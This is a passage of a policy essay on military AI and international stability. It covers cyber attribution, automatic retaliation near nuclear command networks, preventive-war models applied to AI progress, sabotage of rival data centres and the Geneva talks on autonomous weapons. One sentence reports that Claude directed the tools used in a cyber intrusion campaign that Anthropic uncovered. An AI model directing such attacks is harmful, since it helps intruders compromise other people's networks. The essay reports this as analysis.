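Software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, could go further. A proof might show, for example, that no input can make the program misuse the computer's memory. Such proofs used to take experts years. AI can write them faster, and a separate program checks every step, so an AI's mistake in the proof does not get through. A proof of correct memory use would have ruled out the PHP flaws, which were memory errors. Google found a different kind of flaw, in which the developer had mistakenly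 written the program to trust certain users. A proof would have caught that mistake only if someone had stated the correct login rule.

The weak point in this case is the time between writing a patch and installing it. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation called its own two-year delay a structural failure and blamed its security team's decision process and a lack of resources. AI does not automatically solve either problem. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), the forensics expert Hal Pomeranz predicts that many copies of PHP built into other equipment will never receive the patch. Armed forces face the same problem with equipment that they keep for decades and cannot switch off whenever a patch arrives.

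Defenders therefore have better long-term prospects, at least for software that someone still maintains. The danger is greater in the years before they repair old systems, because AI is finding flaws that attackers can use in code that people thought was safe. The PHP flaw, for example, was effectively harmless while nobody knew how to exploit it.

### Finding out who did it

Better software does little to speed up attribution. The attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October came through a commercial service that hides its users' locations, and Amazon could not explain how the attacker had learned of the flaws before they were published. Even the cause of a breach can be uncertain. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research unit linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP, but it withdrew the statement two days later, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass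 attacks remain elusive*.

Attackers also plant false evidence. In February 2018, malware designed to resemble North Korean code disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. American intelligence officials privately blamed Russia within weeks, but prosecutors did not charge Russian military officers until October 2020. A government may therefore know who carried out an attack long before it can persuade others.

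Governments can mistakenly blame a likely enemy for the work of amateurs. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified Pentagon computers. Some of the connections ran through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old Israeli who had advised them.

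AI could make attribution harder by making attackers look alike. Investigators often recognise a group by its tools and habits, but the operators in Anthropic's case mostly used standard open-source tools, which Claude directed. Attackers who use a company's model leave records with that company, which is how Anthropic uncovered the campaign. A group that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no such records.

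### Automatic containment and automatic retaliation

A state that expects to lose a network in minutes has good reason to let software respond. The safest response is to contain the intruder within the state's own network, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password. If the alarm was false, staff lose some working time and reconnect the machine. No foreign government has a reason to strike back, because the response harmed none of them. When an intruder can spread in 27 seconds, waiting for a person to approve the disconnection would often give the intruder time to spread.

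With automatic retaliation, the software also attacks whoever seems responsible. In 2014 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden told *Wired* that the US National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would block cyberattacks and could retaliate without human involvement. The agency did not confirm this. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so the program might hit an innocent one.

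Such a program could also identify the right state but misread its purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 49 of every 50 foreign intrusions into military networks are espionage and one is preparation for war, and that the program identifies the right state nine times in ten. Fewer than 2 in 100 of its counterattacks would then hit a state that was really preparing for war. Nearly all the others would hit either a bystander or a state that was only spying, which governments normally tolerate.

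The best argument for fast retaliation is that it might disable the computer directing an attack and stop the damage. This can work, but code that the intruder has already installed may keep running, and a state can often stop the damage by disconnecting its own machines instead. A state with secret routes into a rival's networks might also fear that the rival will soon find and close them, which in a war creates real pressure to use them first.

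Otherwise a state usually loses little by waiting. Missiles in silos may not survive the first half-hour of a nuclear attack, but a government can respond to a cyberattack weeks later, using sanctions, criminal charges or conventional force as well as cyberattacks of its own. If two rivals both automated retaliation, they would also make possible the rapid feedback that could start a flash war.

### An intruder in a shared network

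These judgements become harder when one network serves both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect the launch of conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. Suppose, during a conventional war, security software flags an unknown account copying files from a server that passes satellite data to both air-defence crews and nuclear commanders.

The intruder may be a spy who wants to know how well the air defences work, or may be learning how to blind the satellites before a nuclear strike. Both tasks need much the same access and begin with copying files. The timing does not show which it is either. A strike is more likely during a war, but so is spying, because each government badly wants to know what the other is planning.

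Automatic containment is no longer fairly safe here, because disconnecting the server would also cut off the nuclear commanders' satellite data. In Blair's timetable, ground radars detect a missile attack at least nine minutes after the satellites do. That delay is longer than the seven minutes the president has to deliberate, so a president relying on radar alone would hear of the attack too late to order a launch before the warheads arrive. The officers who lost the data might also at first mistake the loss for the enemy's opening move.

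The danger is much smaller if the software can block the account without disconnecting the server, or if the data also travel over a separate line that the intruder cannot reach. Engineers have to build and test these options beforehand. Without them, a person who knows what else depends on the server should probably decide whether to disconnect it, even though the intruder may spread further in the meantime.

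Automatic retaliation would be reckless in this case. The program might strike back at a rival's military network that also serves nuclear forces, and the officers running that network would face the same uncertainty about what the intrusion meant. Few people in a government know about its spying operations, so those officers might not know that their own side had broken in first, and might take the retaliation for an unprovoked attack on their nuclear command system in the middle of a war.

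## Rapid change in capability as a cause of insecurity

Most of the dangers described so far come from having only seconds or minutes to decide. Rapid change in military AI could make states insecure even if every weapon were slow. A government may think it would probably win a war today but expect to lose the same war next year. Even with months to check its intelligence and consult allies, it may still conclude that it should fight now.

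Such a war would be preventive. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important than pre-emptive ones, which come from fear of an imminent attack.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon's explanation of why they may still fail to reach it fits into a model with two periods. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p₁*, or a war later with the lower probability *p₂*. A war costs it *c*, the winner takes the benefits of all remaining periods, and a benefit in the second period is worth only *d* times as much as one today. Fighting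 now is therefore worth

*p₁(1 + d) − c*

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most the rising state can do is concede everything in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the rising state is stronger and will offer only enough to make war not worth fighting, which is *p₂ − c*. Peace is therefore worth at most

*1 + d(p₂ − c)*

War pays if fighting is worth more than peace, which rearranges to

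*d(p₁ − p₂) > 1 − p₁ + c(1 − d)*

If *p₁* = 0.8, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.21, so the chance of winning has to fall by more than 0.21 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.23, within one period.

| Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Best value of peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.18 |

In this model, both sides know the odds and understand each other's aims, and neither is unusually aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack.

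A credible promise would prevent the war. In the row where the later chance is 0.5, the rising state will offer 0.4 in the second period. If it could bind itself to offer 0.47 instead, the declining state would do slightly better from peace than from war. The rising state would gain too, because it would get about 0.48 from peace but only 0.38 from a war now, before counting its own losses. But once it is stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and no court could force it to. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon argues that a Russian promise not to press too hard in the Balkans would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

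Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows why the pace of a shift in power matters. In his model, the dispute continues indefinitely and war destroys a share of what the states are fighting over. If that share is a fifth and both states are very patient, war follows when the declining state's chance of winning drops by more than 0.25 in one period. A single drop of 0.3 therefore leads to war, but three drops of 0.1 in separate periods do not, because the rising state can concede enough each time to make up for the small loss ahead.

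The model does not define the length of a period. In practice, it is roughly the time two governments need to agree on a concession and carry it out. A two-year shift is therefore gradual if the governments can strike a new deal every few months, but sudden if their talks take more than two years.

### What the pace of AI progress measures

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year.

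Even small errors in the estimated doubling time lead to large errors in forecasts. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months, which gives sevenfold growth in a year. A defence planner who relied on that figure would expect the horizon to grow about 48-fold over two years, less than half the roughly 100-fold growth that the November figure implies.

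Neither figure measures military power. METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work, as Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR has since added tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

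Results from inside a leading AI company are also less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring a model's training to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that runs a model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish, and that the gap is growing. He disputes the level and rate of progress, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is still rapid change.

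The larger difficulty is that the model of preventive war depends on a change in the chance of winning, and nobody knows how to translate a gain in AI capability into such a change. The outcome of a war also depends on ships, munitions, geography and allies, none of which get ten times better in a year. If software that works for ten times as long raised a country's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.53, its rival would have no reason to attack. The connection between capability and the chance of winning is closest in cyber operations, where the weapon is code.

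A breakthrough in a narrow field could matter more than steady progress in general ability. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) give the example of predicting protein shapes in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, they estimate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. A similar jump in detecting submarines or breaking codes would change the military balance much faster than planners allow for.

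The three wrote the paper for Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and they recommend more work for the national laboratories. They also concede that, as far as they knew, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but add that another country would try to keep such a breakthrough secret.

### Software that nobody can count

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs. Software is much harder to assess this way, since an improved targeting program looks the same from above as the old one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that even direct tests of AI ability are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two sides might go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning.

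Excessive optimism can rule out a settlement even if nobody's strength is changing. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting over something worth 1. If each correctly puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, each will accept any share above 0.4, so they can agree. If each thinks its chance is 65 per cent, each insists on at least 0.55, and the two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than there is to divide.

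Governments could in principle correct such mistakes by showing each other what they have. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to explain why they don't. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them how good its troops were, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it.

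It is especially hard for a state to prove what its software can do. If it shows a rival how it can break into the rival's air-defence network, the rival can use that information to repair the flaw. Without such proof, the rival knows only that the state claims to have the capability and may be bluffing.

AI progress is hard to judge even with the developer's help. METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic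 then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

METR was invited in for 11 weeks, and the top of its range is still more than twice the bottom. A foreign intelligence service would have no such invitation, although its spies might see some of what Anthropic redacted. Military projects are usually more secret than commercial ones, so governments probably know even less about each other's.

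Better information can sometimes make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims during 1939, which made it more willing to fight. Doubt about whether a rival will overtake it can give a state a reason to wait, and certainty would remove that reason. Openness helps when the two sides exaggerate their own strength, but it can do harm when a large shift really is coming and the rising state can't make a believable promise.

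### The security dilemma in AI

The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, is worst when outsiders cannot tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. The two are hard to tell apart with AI, because a model that finds flaws in its owner's networks can also find them in a rival's, and a data centre that runs chatbots one month could train military software the next.

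The security dilemma depends on suspicion about motives, so a government can reduce it if it can convincingly show that its intentions are peaceful. In Fearon's argument, by contrast, the declining state in the two-period model already fully understands its rival's motives. Reassurance about present intentions doesn't help that state, because it worries about what its rival will demand after becoming stronger.

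Rendall and his colleagues think suspicion may be creating a race that does not yet exist. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most mental work. But Rendall and his colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. They also see less secrecy and weaker control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. But if Americans keep talking about a race, Chinese leaders may decide that they have to join it.

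*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) bases its case for restraint largely on the point that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races. The country might be right to race if its rival were certain to do so regardless. The objection is that public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes, so a government that held back because its rival seemed calm could have been fooled. But the same uncertainty can easily lead a government to see a race where there is none, and companies that would profit from a race have a motive to encourage that belief.

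### New versions and unfinished tests

Rapid progress also reduces the time available for testing, even when nobody is careless. Suppose a new military program has 16 serious faults, and every two months of testing finds and fixes half of those that remain. After eight months only one is left. If a better version, also with 16 faults, comes out every four months, and the military deploys each version when the next one appears, every version enters service with four faults. If fear of a rival leads the military to deploy each version after one month, about 11 remain. The Pentagon's demand for new commercial models within 30 days of their release creates this kind of pressure.

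The example is exaggerated in some respects. Many faults carry over from one version to the next, so testers can reuse what they have learned and rerun old tests automatically. A new version may also be more reliable than the one it replaces, in which case waiting to deploy it keeps the less reliable version in use.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing by definition involves giving up some safety for speed. They write about AGI rather than weapons, and their argument does not show how much safety a particular force will give up. The proposal to cut the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds could be a sign of this trade-off, but a wish to save money could also explain it. By contrast, OpenAI reports that its researchers' recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, a period of intense competition. Growth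 picked up after a security incident in July. An accident can therefore make an organisation more careful, at least for a while, but a military accident might involve another country.

A badly tested weapon makes its owner's rivals less secure too. They cannot see which faults remain, and they may mistake an accidental firing for a deliberate attack. They also have to plan for the possibility that the weapon works as well as its owner says. The owner can then end up with a weapon that frightens rivals into arming but is too unreliable to defend against them.

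### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

A state that fears being overtaken in AI might attack the rival's AI programme instead of the rival's armed forces. The most discussed proposal would use this threat as a deterrent. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by methods ranging from covert interference and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

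The two-period model helps to explain the appeal of sabotage. If *c* is so high that the declining state would later give up everything rather than fight, peace is worth at least 1 to it. Fighting now is worth 1.52 − *c* with the earlier numbers, so the state gains by fighting only if *c* is below 0.52, however far it expects to fall. In a full-scale war between nuclear powers, *c* would be many times that. It might be very small for an attack that disabled a few buildings full of computers, provided the rival did not retaliate.

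Critics doubt that this would work as deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite, among others, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who examined what the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. A threat deters only if the target knows what will trigger it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a "bid for dominance" might be a training run that looks much like last month's. METR needed 11 weeks inside a company to produce even a wide estimate of the company's pace, so a rival without that access could easily attack too late or over nothing.

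The attack also has to succeed. A developer can copy a finished model to other sites in advance, and its researchers remember what they learned. Rendall and his colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. If an attack set the rival back six months, the attacker would then face the same choice again, against a rival that had better-protected data centres and resented the attack. In Powell's terms, delay is useful if it spreads a sudden shift over enough time for the two sides to bargain, but an attack would make bargaining harder.

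Physical strikes are even harder to imagine, because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that either would go to war over activity that looks harmless, or that leaders would act on a danger many of them regard as science fiction. But they don't rule out war. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, is more pessimistic and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds it.

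Both views depend on how much a lead in AI would be worth. If superintelligence allowed one state to dominate all the others, almost any risk might seem acceptable to the state about to lose. If it brought only better weapons and faster economic growth, the others could still defend themselves. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. A race could also make more familiar disputes more likely to end in war, even if no one bombed a data centre. A crisis over Taiwan is one example, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

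### Slow adoption and short-lived leads

Advances made in a laboratory can take years to reach deployed forces. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, began in 2020, and the Navy expects to finish it in 2031. Generous and his colleagues note that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If military power changes this slowly, the chance of winning may fall by only a few hundredths a year, far less than the 0.23 in the example.

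Generous and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Defence planners choose weapons meant to last until late in the century by estimating what science will make possible over that time. If AI speeds up science, a rival could find a way to defeat a weapon before its owner can modify it. Slow adoption therefore protects against a sudden shift only if both sides are slow. Software that runs on existing equipment can also enter service much faster than a submarine. American special operations staff, for example, built their threat-warning tool on the first day of the Iran war.

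Leads in AI may not last long, because spies can steal software and rivals can often work out how to build something similar. A state that expects to catch up within a year has less reason to attack, but the leader has more. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.8 while its lead lasts and will be 0.5 after its rival catches up, then in the model it is the declining state and has a reason to fight before the lead disappears. Faster copying reduces the risk of war only if it prevents large leads from opening.

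The model also assumes that leaders know the odds and how they are changing. Leaders who do not notice a shift will not fight to prevent it. Leaders may also act on a shift that isn't happening, particularly if advisers treat a chart of AI performance on software tasks as a forecast of military strength. German leaders in 1914 could follow the growth of the Russian army. A government worried about AI has less information, so it can more easily become complacent or panic.

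Analysts also disagree over whether states are in an arms race at all. The term usually means that rivals build up weapons or military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI did not fit this description, because spending on it was a small part of defence budgets and AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He thinks the contest is more about how well armed forces put widely available technology to use.

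The country with the best AI laboratories need not have the stronger army, because wide adoption can outweigh quality. If one force has software that makes a unit 30 per cent more effective, but only a tenth of its units use it, the whole force gains 3 per cent. A rival whose software makes a unit only 10 per cent more effective gains 6 per cent if 60 per cent of its units use it.

The difference between an arms race and an adoption contest matters for the risk of war. Powell describes a further reason to fight, which is that deterring a rival forever may cost more than trying to remove the threat. A state that spends 0.05 per period on an endless arms race, with a discount factor *d* of 0.9, spends a total of 0.5 in today's terms, which could exceed the cost of a short war. If Scharre is right that spending on military AI is modest, this motive is weak. An adoption contest also moves at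 the pace of training and procurement, and rivals can see some of it in exercises. But it rewards the force that puts new software into service soonest, which increases the pressure to cut testing short.

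## Why international rules lag behind military AI

Governments could ease the pressure to field untested software by agreeing on limits that apply to all of them. They have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to extend the talks by two years. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

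International rules take several forms. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how states should behave. A political commitment is a written promise without legal force, such as the agreement between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. A binding treaty creates legal duties only for the states that join it. A government that breaks a political commitment or a treaty loses trust. Breaking a treaty also breaks the law, although there may be no court that can make the government comply.

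### The argument that rules come too late

Meyer's complaint is part of a longer argument:

1. Military technology changes faster than governments can negotiate.
2. Once armed forces deploy a weapon, people acquire an interest in keeping it.
3. Early use sets a practice that other forces copy.
4. Rules that arrive late will therefore be weaker than rules agreed early would have been.

The first premise proves little without the other two. If a weapon changed quickly but nobody depended on it, states could ban it late and lose little. Under a ban, a force that has bought 10,000 autonomous drones and trained its units to use them would lose money and fighting power, while a force with none would lose only the option of buying them. What states consistently do and accept as law can also become binding custom. If many armies let software choose targets and few governments object, it becomes harder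 to argue that the law forbids it. Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International made this case before the November conference, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), when she urged states to act before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice".

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 2014 supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons had to base their case largely on weapons that did not yet exist. By November 2026 they could point to the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, but Russia, which had launched the drone, was leading the opposition to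 binding rules.

Because an early rule may address the wrong danger, Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions they could easily correct, rather than to regulate everything early. For weapons, that might mean a short agreement with regular reviews instead of a detailed one that states could rarely amend.

### Twelve years of talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and states can add protocols to cover new kinds of weapon. In 2013 the parties authorised an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a formal group of governmental experts.

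Meduza reported that in 2018 only 26 of 88 participating states favoured a complete ban, and that Russia, the United States and Israel did not. The group agreed on guiding principles in 2019, including that people remain responsible for how they use these weapons. Two years later the convention's review conference, which meets every five years, failed to go further. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes a deadlock much like the latest one, with Russia and the United States resisting binding limits. The Swiss delegation already warned then that technology might overtake the discussions.

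In 2023 the experts received a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called this a carefully crafted formula when he read it out in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. "Elements" meant building blocks rather than a finished text, and "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the result would be binding. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the mandate because it favoured neither side.

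The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). For the first time, states had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They had also agreed that using these weapons requires "control" and "human judgment", and that people stay accountable.

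States weakened the text to reach agreement. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Ireland and Norway listed what had been dropped from the final text, including requirements that the weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable, and that states review them again after modifying them. These are the provisions that would have mattered most for weapons whose software changes every few months.

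The pace of the talks was also partly a choice. In den Bosch counted 30 days of formal meetings in three years. He also held many informal consultations, and delegates need time to consult their capitals. But the states that set the calendar could have scheduled more than ten days of formal meetings a year if they had treated the matter as urgent.

### The November 2026 conference

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

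The three opponents took different positions. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons might reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. The United States proposed a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines. It also wanted expert subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Israel stressed that the experts' report left open the legal form of any outcome. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it had also warned that initiatives outside the convention could fragment the effort.

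Reports conflict about France and Germany. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists both among the countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules, but Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* lists them among those against a binding law. In September France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but was ready to work on whatever could win consensus, which may explain the conflicting reports. China says it would favour a binding instrument once conditions have matured. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French analyst, calls China's position a calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

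The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a decision by objecting. If each of the 128 states had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody would object is

*0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28*

Governments influence one another, and most dislike blocking a decision alone, but Russia was willing to. On the first day of the talks, it held up the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of each session, and no other state supported the demand. Diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said that Russia was deliberately obstructing them, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept.

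Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the last hours of the talks. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Anews, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. They may recommend a binding protocol.

The change of verb probably matters less than Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty, suggests. He treats it as a serious defeat, but Russia could have blocked the final text even under a mandate to negotiate. Still, such a mandate would have committed states to bargaining over a treaty, and a government that then refused one would have had to explain why. The agreed wording lets Russia take part for two years without accepting that a treaty is the goal.

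### Votes and voluntary commitments

Most states have made their preference clear at the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its First Committee, where all members first consider disarmament proposals, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The full Assembly voted in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, *UN*, 2025), more votes followed in 2025 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*), and the First Committee voted again in October 2026 (Excélsior).

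| Year | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| 2026 | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support for resolutions on autonomous weapons has barely changed, even though the 2023 resolution mainly asked for a report and the 2026 one called for negotiations. The opposition now has more military power. The United States did not vote against the resolutions in 2023 or 2024, but in 2026 it opposed one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

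States can agree on a principle without agreeing on a text. Britain, France and the United States have made their own promises on human control, but they voted against a resolution demanding it for nuclear command, control and communications systems, which include much more than the order to launch.

Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind anyone. Governments can also make political commitments, which they can write quickly. The United States published the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and a revised version that November. More than 50 states eventually endorsed it, promising, among other things, to test their systems rigorously, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. China and Russia did not. The Pentagon's complaint about slow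 testing, made in its 2026 AI strategy, suggests that a government can also change its priorities without formally leaving such a declaration.

A series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint call to action. A similar number endorsed a fuller document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only about 35 states endorsed the summit's document, and the United States and China were not among them. UDLAP's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, which summarises an article by Horowitz and Kahn, attributes the decline to tension between the great powers and uncertainty within alliances. Support fell even though the Spanish document was not binding and no state could veto it, so the consensus rule in Geneva cannot be the only obstacle.

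### What a hundredfold rise would change

By METR's measure, the length of task that AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the rise over a negotiation would be

*rise = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)*

| Length of process | Doublings | Rise in task length |
|---|---|---|
| One year, as the seven states proposed | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Two years, as agreed | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Five years, as the United States proposed | 16.7 | 100,000 times |

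The last row is more a warning about extrapolation than a forecast. If models handled one-hour tasks at the start, they would handle tasks of about 50 working years by the end, which nobody could test. But even the two-year figure suggests that delegates will write rules for software very different from what they know today.

The rules will not necessarily be a hundred times more outdated, because many of them do not depend on how good the software is. Suppose an instrument has ten clauses. Eight cover people's duties, such as who authorises an attack, what records they keep and who answers for mistakes. The other two set a minimum accuracy for image-recognition programs. Better software could make those two useless within months, but the other eight would still apply. Similarly, a rule against letting a weapon like the Zaporizhzhia drone pick its own target does not depend on the latest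 models, because such a weapon can run on a small commercial computer.

Rapid progress is more likely to make a rule too narrow than obsolete. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, not decision-support software such as Maven. If most of the progress of the next two years goes into such software, the new instrument could be sound on autonomous weapons but have little to do with how armies choose most of their targets. Two years also give armies time to buy more of the disputed weapons, which strengthens the argument's second premise even if the text remains relevant.

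### Lasers, gas and unexploded shells

Early rules have clearly succeeded at least once. In October 1995 the parties to the same Geneva convention, deciding by consensus, banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese manufacturer had already offered such a weapon for sale, and the Pentagon was developing a rifle-mounted one, which it cancelled at about the time of the ban. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

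The ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept because it was narrow. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and gave up a weapon that few of them valued. Autonomy is more like lasers in general than like blinding lasers, since it has many uses and armies want most of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It proposes to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

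Poison gas fits the lag argument less well. In 1899 states banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas, before any army had used them on a large scale. In April 1915 German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders rather than projectiles, and soon both sides were firing gas shells as well. The rule failed even though it came early, partly because states had written it for one device and mainly because each side, once at war, feared falling behind the other.

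After the war, states tried again with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use in war of poisonous gases and similar "liquids, materials or devices". That wording was broad enough to cover nerve agents, which German chemists discovered about a decade later. The protocol was still weak. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and Iraq used gas extensively in the 1980s. In 1993 governments agreed to a treaty that also banned possession and provided for inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

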